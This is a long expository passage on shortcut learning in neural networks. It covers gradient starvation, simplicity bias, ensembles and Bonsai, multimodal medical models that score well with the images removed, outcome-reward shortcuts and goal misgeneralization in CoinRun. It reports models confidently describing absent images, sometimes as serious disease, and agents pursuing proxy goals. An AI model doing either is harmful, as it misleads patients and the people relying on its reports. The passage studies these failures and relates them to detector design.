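The two studies used different networks and different rules for how much of an image is enough, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But if such choices can reverse the relation between subset size and correctness, the size of one subset is a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, counted the separate sufficient parts of each image. They found six in one photograph of a cat, including the left ear and the striped body. Across 50,000 ImageNet photographs, ResNet-101's accuracy was 53.8% where they found only one sufficient part, 80.8% where they found two, and 93.7% where they found ten or more.

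Some of this reflects how typical the photographs are. Among images that the network labelled "pizza", those with one sufficient part often showed pizzas without tomato sauce or toppings, or no pizza at all. Kawano and colleagues partly avoided this problem by running many networks on the same 1,000 photographs. Networks with more sufficient parts per image were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical rankings). Kawano and colleagues also tested two networks on 75 distorted versions of ImageNet, where the number of sufficient parts again correlated with accuracy, at 0.92. The number of sufficient parts thus predicts accuracy better than subset size does, although the more accurate networks also differ in design and training.

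### Two ways to enlarge the subsets

Changing a network and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Carter and colleagues tried two changes. The first was to use an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18s scored 96.1% on ordinary photographs and 77.0% on damaged ones, compared with 95.2% and 75.1% for a single network. The ensemble's sufficient subsets were also larger than those of its members. Carter and colleagues suggest that different networks rely on different signals, so the ensemble needs several signals at once to be confident.

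The second change was *input dropout*, which deleted each pixel with a probability of 20% in both training and testing. ResNet20 lost 1.5 points on ordinary photographs and gained 6 on damaged ones. ResNet18 lost 1 point and gained about 5, while VGG16 lost 2.6 and gained 6.3. Sufficient subsets grew with this change too.

These results fit the claim that broader use of evidence makes a model more robust, but both changes could have helped for other reasons. Averaging cancels some of the individual networks' errors. Input dropout trains a network on photographs with missing pixels, which could prepare it for the other kinds of damage in the robustness test. Neither experiment increased the amount of evidence used while holding everything else fixed.

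In MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, Carter mostly blames the datasets and asks how to change them so that models learn to classify images more like people do. One option is to photograph objects against uninformative backgrounds.

### Questions that models answer without the image

Most current image models are multimodal, meaning they take a picture together with a written question and reply in words. The question is also evidence, so a model may not need the picture. Researchers test this by removing the picture and asking the same question.

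Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks with all the images removed. The models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images, and medical benchmarks were at the upper end of that range. In a separate test, models asked about a missing picture usually described it anyway, with no sign of doubt, which Asadi and colleagues call a *mirage*. The medical images that the models invented tended to show serious disease.

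The 70–80% figure includes lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get half of them right. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 44% without images and 65.5% with them, so it kept two-thirds of its accuracy. Guessing would score 20%, and if we subtract that from both scores, it kept just over half.

Text alone can be enough for a very high score on an image benchmark. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the public questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen questions from that benchmark, it beat the leading multimodal models, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned regularities in how the questions are written, which would not help with a real patient.

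Asadi and colleagues also filtered three benchmarks by discarding every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But the filter also discards many questions that do require the image, because with five options and three models guessing independently, at least one model would be right on about 49% of the questions. GPT-5.1's final score is below the 20% expected from guessing, probably because the filter keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer.

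*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the picture. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the picture and 37.7% without it, while guessing would give 20%. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score fell to 20% without the picture and rose to 90.9% with it. The original wrong options had apparently helped it to guess. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% without pictures because it usually refused to answer, which is arguably the better response.

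In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such giveaways in six collections of medical questions. A panel of openly available models averaged 62.6% accuracy when given the image, question and answer options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. In 306 questions, the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Making the options more alike, without changing the correct answer, lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. The researchers also searched the images for incidental cues and found 856 strong candidates in which an arrow or similar mark might hint at the answer, and 65 images with visible text that could reveal it or narrow it down. These counts include cues that models could have used, whether or not they did, and an arrow can be a legitimate part of a question.

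The image matters much more for some questions than for others. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the images from 2,579 questions in Japanese licensing exams. Proprietary models lost 5.7 points on the questions for physicians but 39.8 on those for public health nurses. Models specialized for medicine lost little, and many of their correct answers stayed correct without the images. *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses real online consultations instead of exam questions, found that images raised the scores of leading models by 14 to 20 points. Current general-purpose models therefore do use images, at least when the text leaves out relevant information.

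Removing an image can hurt a model's written reasoning more than its answers. When *OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced the images with blank ones, accuracy fell by roughly 25%, but the models' reasoning scores, which were graded against a checklist for each case, fell by 30–51%. Someone who saw only the reasoning might not notice the problem, since Asadi and colleagues found that descriptions of missing images looked no different from descriptions of real ones.

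### Swapping the image instead of removing it

Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that a model that answers correctly without the image may still use it when given it. A test can show whether the model does so only if the image conflicts with the original answer.

For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture with one that made a wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as a sign of brittle associations between pictures and answers. But a model that ignored the picture would give the same answer to both versions of a question, so its two scores could not add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's scores add up to 135%, so its answer must have changed with the picture in at least a third of the cases.

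Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of this kind in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to eight openly available systems, two of which received only the text. For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the X-ray with another patient's, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. A system that read X-rays perfectly would change every answer when the correct answer changed and none when it stayed the same.

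One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question, whatever the image. Mistral Small 4 changed 15% of its correct answers after opposite swaps and 14% after matching ones, so its changes were almost unrelated to the finding. The other three multimodal models and an image-only classifier responded to the finding, changing 48–60% of their correct answers after opposite swaps and 18–26% after matching ones. Even these systems kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray supported the opposite answer.

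Overall accuracy alone would have hidden much of this. A model that saw only the text scored 55.3% overall, ahead of two of the multimodal models. But on the questions that required the image, the best multimodal model beat it by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on "yes" cases and accuracy on "no" cases.

Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. The three multimodal models that used the image then changed 18–34% of their correct answers. When an equally large region elsewhere was hidden, usually in the mirror-image position, they changed 10–15%. The marked region had some influence, but most correct answers did not change when it was hidden. The models may have relied on other signs of the same disease, on incidental features of the X-ray, or on how often the named finding occurs. They were no more confident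 when a correct answer depended on the marked region. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Training can teach models to decline when the evidence is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave models blank or mismatched images and measured how often they answered as if the evidence were there. Training lowered that rate from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. The trained models no longer described blank images, and their remaining failures involved real images of the right kind from a different case. They also declined some questions with valid images.

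## Why does training stop at evidence that suffices?

For each training example, a neural network predicts a label, and a *loss function* measures the error. The training algorithm, gradient descent, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. How far each weight moves depends on its *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. When the network labels an example correctly and with high confidence, the loss and its gradients are close to zero, so the example barely changes the weights. If one cue is enough to reach that point, training can effectively end before the network has learned the other cues.

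### Two perfect cues

Suppose the ruler and a ragged outline each separate the malignant lesions in the hospital's archive from the benign ones perfectly. A very simple classifier adds up the evidence from both, and the absence of a cue counts as evidence for "benign":

$$m = a\,w_1 + b\,w_2$$

The *margin* m is the total evidence for the right label. The weights on the ruler and the outline are w₁ and w₂, and a and b are the strengths of the two cues, meaning how large a signal each produces in the input. The classifier gives the right label a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The usual loss for such a classifier is the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy, which here equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Gradient descent then changes the weights at these rates:

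$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = \frac{a}{1+e^{m}} \qquad\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = \frac{b}{1+e^{m}}$$

Both rates contain 1/(1 + eᵐ), the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. As the ruler raises the margin, this probability falls, so the outline's weight also grows more slowly, even if the classifier has learned little about outlines.

If the ruler has strength 3, the outline has strength 1, and both weights start at zero, the weights grow in a ratio of three to one. Each cue contributes its weight times its strength, so the ruler supplies nine-tenths of the margin. When the classifier reaches 99% confidence on the archive, it would be only 61% confident given a ragged outline and no information about rulers. If the archive had contained no rulers, the same amount of training would have made it 90% confident from the outline alone. The outline is equally informative in both cases,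 but the ruler removes most of the error that would have trained the classifier to use the outline. Training for longer does not change the proportions. In the clinic that photographs every lesion beside a ruler, the ruler would outweigh a smooth outline by nine to one.

### Gradient starvation in networks

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect *gradient starvation*. They analysed a small network and two cues that differ in frequency. Every example of a class contains the first cue, but only a fraction λ contains the second, and neither occurs outside the class. If training stops once the network is at least 1 − δ confident about every example of the class, its confidence in an example with only the second cue is at most

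$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda \log\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)}}$$

If a tenth of the examples contain the second cue and training continues to 99.99% confidence, this limit is 72%, even though the second cue perfectly predicts the class.

They also trained a standard deep network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats. Every training photograph still showed the animal's shape, ears and fur. The network classified all new photographs with the same alteration correctly, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones.

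A more general definition comes from Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*. Let s₁ be the strength of the first feature in the training data, and z₂* the fully trained network's response to the second. The first feature starves the second if

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Making the first feature stronger weakens what the network learns about the second. This has been proved for cases where the two features differ in strength and the examples link them, so that learning one affects the other. The proof covers two-class tasks and very wide networks, whose outputs are almost a linear function of their weights.

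A small change in the data can lead a network to use only part of the evidence. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical positions. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

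Starvation can be useful when the strongest cues stay reliable, because ignoring the weaker ones keeps a network from fitting accidental details of its training examples. Both papers suggest that this may partly explain why very large networks work well on new data of the same kind.

A starved cue does not always vanish. In the example above, the outline kept a tenth of the margin. In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) proved that ordinary training of a small image network learns stable and unstable features at the same time, and learns faster whichever correlates more strongly with the label. They argue that this explains why other researchers could make a network much more robust by retraining only its last layer on unbiased data. The stable feature was already in the network, but the last layer gave it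 too little weight.

### Why equally good models can differ elsewhere

Starvation concerns the speed of learning, so one might hope that a better optimizer would remove the problem. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, argue that even perfect optimization would leave useful features out. They treat a network as a *representation*, a set of features Φ, with a linear classifier on top. Let C_P(Φ) be the lowest average loss that any linear classifier can reach with those features on data from a distribution P. Their argument has four steps:

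1. Adding features never raises this loss, because the classifier can give the new ones a weight of zero.
2. Two representations carry *equivalent information* if joining them improves on neither, so that C_P(Φ₁) = C_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) = C_P(Φ₂).
3. Suppose both representations are optimal, meaning that no other has a lower loss on P. The joined representation cannot do better than the optimum, and by the first step it cannot do worse. Any two optimal representations are therefore equivalent.
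4. All three losses are averages over P. On another distribution Q they may differ, and joining the representations may then help a great deal.

If one network has learned only the ruler and another only the outline, each is perfect on the hospital's archive, so joining them can't improve accuracy there. In the clinic without rulers, the first network's feature has the same value for every lesion, so it is useless, but the second network's still works. A joined network would contain the feature the clinic needs, although someone might have to retrain the classifier on top to give it enough weight.

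Zhang and Bottou use "information" narrowly, to mean what a linear classifier can exploit. They also assume that training finds the true optimum and that nothing limits the number of features. Real networks only come close to meeting these assumptions, so averaging several of them usually improves accuracy slightly, even on familiar data.

### How weight decay prunes features

Training can also remove a feature that the network has already learned. One cause is *weight decay*, a standard technique that penalizes the sum of the squared weights to discourage needlessly complicated solutions.

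In the simple two-cue classifier, weight decay would not remove the outline, because the squared penalty for a given margin is smallest when the weights stay at three to one. A deep network behaves differently because a signal passes through several layers. Suppose each cue's overall weight w is the product of two weights, u and v, in successive layers. The smallest possible value of u² + v² is then 2|w|, so the penalty depends on |w₁| + |w₂| instead of the squares. Reaching a margin of 3 takes a total weight of 1 using only the ruler, 3 using only the outline, and something in between using both. The penalty is therefore smallest when all the weight is on the ruler.

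In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) found a similar tendency in real networks, although they are more complicated. Weight decay concentrated the networks' weight matrices in fewer dominant directions, even though the penalty has no term for directions.

Zhang and Bottou measured how much this can hurt performance on a new task. They trained a ResNet18 on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, froze its features, and trained a new linear classifier on them for the 100 categories of CIFAR-100. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 first, weight decay raised accuracy there from 70.4% to 76.8% and lowered transfer accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 78.9% to 75.9%. A possible reason for the smaller drop is that a network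 needs more features to tell 100 categories apart than ten, so fewer of them are redundant. However, the experiment tests features on new categories, which is a bigger change than new photographs of the same categories.

### Joining separately trained networks

If one training run leaves out useful features, several runs may leave out different ones. Zhang and Bottou tested this by training copies of a ResNet50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then joined the copies' features and trained a linear classifier on them for other image collections, including iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

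| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 23.5 | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 |
| One ResNet50, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5 | 38.7 | 74.8 |
| Four ResNet50s, joined and trained as one | 94 | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 |
| Four ResNet50s, trained separately, then joined | 94 | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 |
| Ten ResNet50s, trained separately, then joined | 235 | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 |

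The ten joined networks have fewer parameters than the wide network but perform about as well on ImageNet, the original task, and 11 points better on iNaturalist, a new one. The argument about equivalent information predicts this pattern.

The two groups of four networks give the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture and supply the same number of features. Four networks trained together were 4 points more accurate on iNaturalist than a single network, and training the four separately added nearly 5 more points. When the four trained together, the group relied almost entirely on one of them, and their individual accuracies on ImageNet differed by as much as 73 points. This resembles starvation between whole networks, because once one network has reduced the error, the others have little left to learn from.

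Other features appear during training and later disappear. Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots of a network during one run with a high learning rate, and joined their features. On tasks with only one or five labelled examples per category, the joined snapshots did about as well as five separate networks and clearly better than the best single snapshot. The network had learned a variety of features during the run but never had them all at once. Further training can also undo the benefit of joining. When Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned the joined networks together on a new task, accuracy was poor, but it was high when they fine-tuned each network separately and joined them afterwards.

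One experiment resembles the hospital's situation. It uses CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Ordinary training reached 66.6% on average, while joining the features of 20 networks reached 76.5% without any labels from the new hospital. The standard deviation between repeated runs also fell from about 10 points to half a point, so the result depended less on the random seed.

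### Making one training process collect more

Joined networks can all still learn the same dominant cue, so researchers have tried to make training use other cues as well. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed *spectral decoupling*, which replaces the penalty on a network's weights with a penalty on the size of its outputs. They tested it on Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour predicts the label better than its shape does in training but usually indicates the wrong label in the test. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test and spectral decoupling 68.4%, while a network given only grey digits scored 73.0%. The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned colour. On blank coloured images, it based its predictions on colour, as the ordinary network did, but with less confidence, so shape could override colour when both were present. This is fairly literally comprehensive use, although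 the researchers chose the penalty's size with the help of the test data.

Yunis points out that spectral decoupling needs data in which the simple cue sometimes fails. In the two-cue classifier, if the ruler never fails, a penalty on the margin makes training stop at a lower confidence, but the weights still grow in a three-to-one ratio.

*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) introduces Bonsai, an algorithm that uses a network's mistakes to find cues it missed. Bonsai trains a network in the ordinary way, then sorts the training examples into those the network got right and those it got wrong. It then trains a second network from scratch to reduce the loss on whichever group has the higher loss. A network that relied only on the first network's cue would do badly on the group of mistakes, so the second has to learn something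 else. After one or more rounds, a final network learns to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier networks, so its features have to support all of those predictions.

On the tumour images, a classifier trained on features from two rounds of Bonsai reached 78.2%, slightly above the 20 joined networks. The networks from the two rounds had scored 66.6% and 73.2% on their own, so the gain came from combining their features. The network from a third round scored 61.8%, and adding its features lowered the combined accuracy to 72.9%. Later rounds find weaker cues, which take up some of the limited capacity of a fixed-size final network.

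Collecting features also does not determine which ones a classifier will use. On Colored MNIST, an ordinary classifier trained on Bonsai's features scored only 35.6%, because colour remained the better predictor in the training data. With the same features, methods that compare several training sets and penalize cues whose reliability varies between them reached about 70%.

Bonsai has no second round if the first network makes no errors. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou defend this by noting that a feature that predicts the label perfectly in every training environment already counts as a solution for methods of this kind. But on an archive where the ruler predicts the label perfectly, Bonsai would return the ruler model.

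*Feature-augmented training*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, also divides the data by right and wrong predictions, but it keeps training a single network, which avoids training a series of fresh networks and copying them at the end. In each round, the network has to reduce its loss on the examples it got wrong while keeping its loss low on those it got right. Chen, Huang and colleagues report better results on Colored MNIST and on six datasets with natural distribution shifts. Since the method looks for new features in misclassified examples, it would also have no examples to learn them from if a shortcut predicted every training label correctly.

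Yunis tried to solve that harder problem. In one test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. A 0 always came with a car, and a 1 with a truck. Networks normally solve this task from the digit and ignore the photograph. After each round of training, Yunis recorded the three strongest directions in each of the network's weight matrices and prevented the next network from using them. In the first rounds, swapping cars and trucks did not change the predictions. In later rounds, it caused errors on more than 60% of the pictures, so the networks had begun to rely on the photographs, even though the digit alone was enough to determine the label. These later networks also made more errors on ordinary test pictures, because cars and trucks are harder to tell apart than digits.

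The method did not carry over to larger image networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ten networks on small ImageNet pictures and tested their joined features on CIFAR-100. An ensemble with blocked directions scored 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. Both beat a single network four times as wide (25.1%), which agrees with Zhang and Bottou's result. A different method, which penalized each new network for representing the images the same way as earlier ones, raised accuracy to 35.7%.

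For language models, none of these methods beat varying the random seed. Yunis trained small models on simple stories and measured how well they predicted text from Simple English Wikipedia. An ensemble of six models with different seeds predicted the Wikipedia text better than one larger model, though it did slightly worse on the stories. The ensemble's loss on the Wikipedia text was 7.68 (lower is better). Yunis then tried the similarity penalty, rewards for making different predictions, and extra weight on words that earlier models had predicted wrongly or without confidence. The best versions had losses between 7.65 and 7.72, which is within the variation between runs.

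The similarity penalty made the models' internal representations differ, but their gradients on the prediction task stayed similar. Yunis takes this to mean that the models satisfied the penalty without changing what they predicted. The losses are also high for a language model, so it is unclear whether the methods would help models that predict the new text well.

### Rewards for the final answer

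Developers also train language models with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics, for example, the reward may depend only on whether the final answer is correct, so the model's written reasoning affects the reward only through that answer.

The two-cue example suggests that such rewards have the same tendency. If a model chooses between two answers, earns 1 for the right one, and chooses it with probability p, its average reward is p. The gradient of this reward with respect to each cue's weight is the cue's strength times p(1 − p), compared with the strength times 1 − p for the logistic loss. The weights again grow in a three-to-one ratio, and the gradient again shrinks toward zero as the first cue makes the model confident. A language model that reasons in words before answering is much more complicated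 than this example, and it starts with much knowledge from earlier training.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, offer a more general argument. They divide the useful content of a problem into a shortcut S and the real reasoning C, and let R be the reward. They assume that in the training data

$$R \perp C \mid S$$

which means that once the shortcut is known, the real reasoning provides no further information about the reward. They also assume that the shortcut is much easier to learn. A model that represents only the shortcut can then earn as much reward as one that also reasons, and because training favours what is easy, they conclude that it leans towards the shortcut.

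The first assumption is demanding because it holds exactly only if a shortcut predicts the reward as well as real reasoning does. Suppose the shortcut gives the right answer to 90% of the training problems, and reasoning gives it to all of them. Reasoning then provides further information about which answers will earn the reward on the remaining 10%. A model that reasons would earn 1.0 on average instead of 0.9, so training could reinforce the reasoning. The assumption seems unlikely to hold for mathematics problems with many possible numerical answers, where superficial features rarely reveal the exact number. It is more plausible for yes-or-no questions, or for multiple-choice questions with giveaways in the options.

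The conclusion also depends heavily on the second assumption. The proof shows that a representation based on the shortcut can earn the full reward, but it concludes that training favours the shortcut only by assuming that the shortcut is easier. It does not analyse any particular reinforcement-learning algorithm, and most of it would apply equally to ordinary training on labelled answers.

A second theorem shows that a model that uses only the shortcut has a loss of at least (1 − η)δ across all problem types, however many more problems of the familiar types the developers add. Here η is the share of problem types for which the shortcut works, and δ is the smallest average loss on any type where it fails.

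To test the theory, Chen, Zhang and colleagues took 472 mathematics problems and had another model rewrite them with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. They compared models rewarded for the final answer with models trained with *process supervision*, which scores each step of the reasoning. After training on final answers, Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available language model, scored 79.2% on the original problems and 43.6% on the altered ones. After process supervision, it scored 81.1% and 73.4%. Two other models showed the same pattern. Some of the models trained on final answers restated the new rule correctly and then calculated by the old one.

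Those are large differences, but their cause is uncertain. The paper describes the training only briefly and gives no scores from before it. Rewarding final answers may have created the reliance on the usual order of operations, or may only have failed to remove a habit from earlier training. The usual order is also an odd example of a shortcut, because it is the correct reasoning on ordinary problems, and checking the steps of those problems would not discourage it. If only the process-supervised models practiced with altered rules, that practice may explain their advantage.

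*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that tries to detect from gradients which training examples encourage shortcuts. One sign is that an example's gradient points in a different direction from the gradient on a trusted validation set. The other is that most of its gradient comes from the words of the final answer rather than the reasoning before it. The method gives such examples less weight and removes part of their gradient.

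In one of the three artificial tasks, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number is at least 5. On examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the full method raised accuracy across the tasks from 19.4% to 87.9%, while either half alone reached only about 40%.

This experiment used supervised training, so it does not test reinforcement learning, and the model was very small, with 3.2 million parameters. The task also differs from starvation because the shortcut determined the labels of 70% of the training examples, and the true rule determined only 30%. Where the two disagreed, most labels were wrong by the true rule, so a model that followed the shortcut was fitting the majority of its data. The method's signal to prefer the true rule came from the validation set, in which every label followed that rule.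 To assemble such a set for a real task, someone must already know which evidence should decide the answer.

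## When two cues always agree in training, which one does a model follow?

Suppose again that a ragged outline and a ruler each separate the lesions in the hospital's archive perfectly. A *conflict test* can show which cue a classifier has learned. Researchers train a model on data where the two cues agree, then test it on cases where they disagree, such as ragged lesions without a ruler and smooth lesions with one. Either classification of these lesions is consistent with the training data, so the result depends on the model and the training method.

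### Simple cues and complex ones

One long-standing answer is that models follow the simpler cue. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to have cues of differing simplicity. They measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as the cue allows, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler cue. One cue needs a single threshold, with one class on each side. Another arranges the classes in five alternating bands, so its boundary needs four pieces. Each cue predicts the label perfectly on its own.

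To find out which cue a network relied on, Shah and colleagues shuffled one cue's values among the examples, which removed its connection to the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple cue, but did not fall when they shuffled all the complex cues together, even with 249 complex cues and only one simple one. The networks could learn the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing. Shah and colleagues also tried pictures that pair a digit with a car or a truck, like the ones Yunis later used. Four standard image networks classified these perfectly from the digit and ignored the vehicle, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

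A model can follow a simple cue even when a complex one is more accurate. In another dataset, a model could reach 95% accuracy using the simple cue alone and 100% using any one of the complex cues. The networks scored about 95% and relied only on the simple cue. Ensembles of independently trained networks also ignored every complex cue. Joining separately trained networks, which helped Zhang and Bottou, may therefore do little when one cue is so much simpler that networks learn it whatever the random seed.

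These results come from data built to separate simple cues from complex ones. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier work used such data because features had no general, rigorous definition. The paper gives a rigorous account, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Nobody can count the straight pieces needed to recognize a lie in a paragraph, so work on language has had to measure how easily a model learns each cue.

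### Shortcuts in reading comprehension

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared three shortcuts for finding an answer in a passage. A model can look in the first sentence, look in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, or pick the only name or date of the right type. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that all three shortcuts solve, then tested them on questions that only one or none solves. Both models did best where the first-sentence shortcut worked. They also did better where one of the other two worked than where none did, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts, whereas models trained on Shah and colleagues' data relied on only one cue.

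In multiple-choice questions, the models could choose the option containing a word that appears unusually often in correct options, or the option that shares the most words with the passage and question. They relied more on word overlap early in training, but more on the frequent word by the end. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that these models can detect overlap from the start but need hundreds of training steps to detect a regularity specific to one dataset. Which cue a model follows can therefore depend on when training stops.

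They measured ease of learning by training a model on growing portions of a dataset and adding up its errors, in bits, on each next portion. A low total means the model learned quickly. For BERT on one collection of questions, the total was 6.3 kilobits when only the first-sentence shortcut worked and about 12 kilobits when only one of the other shortcuts did. The model usually followed the shortcut with the lowest total, though RoBERTa on another collection was an exception.

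Shinoda and colleagues then added training questions on which a shortcut fails. Models became equally accurate on questions where the shortcut works and questions where it fails when these counterexamples made up 70% of the training set for the first-sentence shortcut, 80% for the telltale word and 90% for word overlap. Easier shortcuts therefore needed fewer counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues had found the opposite in simple grammatical tasks, where cues that were easier to extract needed more counterexamples. The results may differ because Shinoda and colleagues looked for equal accuracy on both kinds of question, while Lovering and colleagues looked for low error on the counterexamples.

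### A strength score for each feature

In August 2026, researchers ran conflict tests on 37 features of text, from obvious ones, such as whether a passage was in Spanish or English, to subtler ones, such as whether it hedged its claims or contained a lie. Language models wrote passages with each combination of two features and checked that the features were present. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 were usable. The researchers trained on both ways of matching up each usable pair, for a total of 1,326 contests. In one, the model learned to separate Spanish code from English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

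The researchers compared two kinds of classifier, both based on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. One was the model itself after *fine-tuning*, further training that adjusts all its weights. The other was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the unchanged model's internal activations, averaged over the passage. For features A and B, they measured the margin by which a classifier followed A rather than B on the conflicting passages, and found that one number per feature was enough to approximate it:

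$$\text{margin}(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

Here s is a feature's *strength*. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. The margin is the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in nats, so a margin of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1. To test the scores, the researchers left out a given pair, estimated the scores from the remaining data, and predicted that pair's winner.

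| | Fine-tuned model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose winner the scores predicted | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Trios in which A beats B, B beats C and A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Average shift when the losing feature becomes more blatant | 3.7 nats | 0.2 nats |
| Effect of naming the intended feature in the prompt | usually a shift towards it | almost none |

The strongest features included the language of the passage and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters throughout. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and a writer's references to itself as an AI were among the weakest. In Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, harmfulness became more competitive after fine-tuning, while the other three gained less. A developer who trains a lie detector on examples where lies coincide with some stylistic habit may therefore get a classifier that detects the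 habit instead of the lies. In one contest between lying and emotional tone, the classifier gave odds of about 270 to 1 that a calm passage about tides, in which every sentence was false, belonged with the calm, truthful passages.

For probes, a short calculation explains the scores. Suppose feature A moves the average activation by u in one class and −u in the other, and feature B moves it by v and −v. When the two features coincide in training, the class averages lie at u + v and −u − v from the midpoint, so a simple probe measures how far an activation lies in the direction u + v. A conflicting passage lies at u − v, and its score is

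$$(u+v)\cdot(u-v) = |u|^2 - |v|^2$$

The probe follows whichever feature changes the activations more. Since the probe leaves the model unchanged, making the lies more outrageous or naming the feature in the prompt helps only if it changes those activations, and it hardly did. Fine-tuning can change how the model uses the passage. When the researchers stated which feature to classify by, the fine-tuned model relied on it more in the large majority of cases, although it relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named. The two kinds of classifier also ranked the features differently (the rank correlation was 0.63), so a feature's strength depends on the classifier as well as the text.

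A single number for each feature's strength doesn't explain some of the results. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones followed mood. When the researchers paired confidence with sadness instead, the model followed confidence. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that used neither and gave nearly every passage the same label.

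The researchers used AI tools to carry out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but put the chance that the overall account is correct at around 80%. Their biggest worry is the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. The main ranking was similar across several other models, with correlations of 0.98–0.99 for probes and 0.82–0.92 for fine-tuning.

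In a smaller set of tests, the researchers trained the model to behave differently on the two classes, for instance by replying cheerfully to one and gloomily to the other. Whenever one feature was clearly stronger, the model's behaviour depended on the same feature as its labels had.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of such a competition in behaviour comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for touching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

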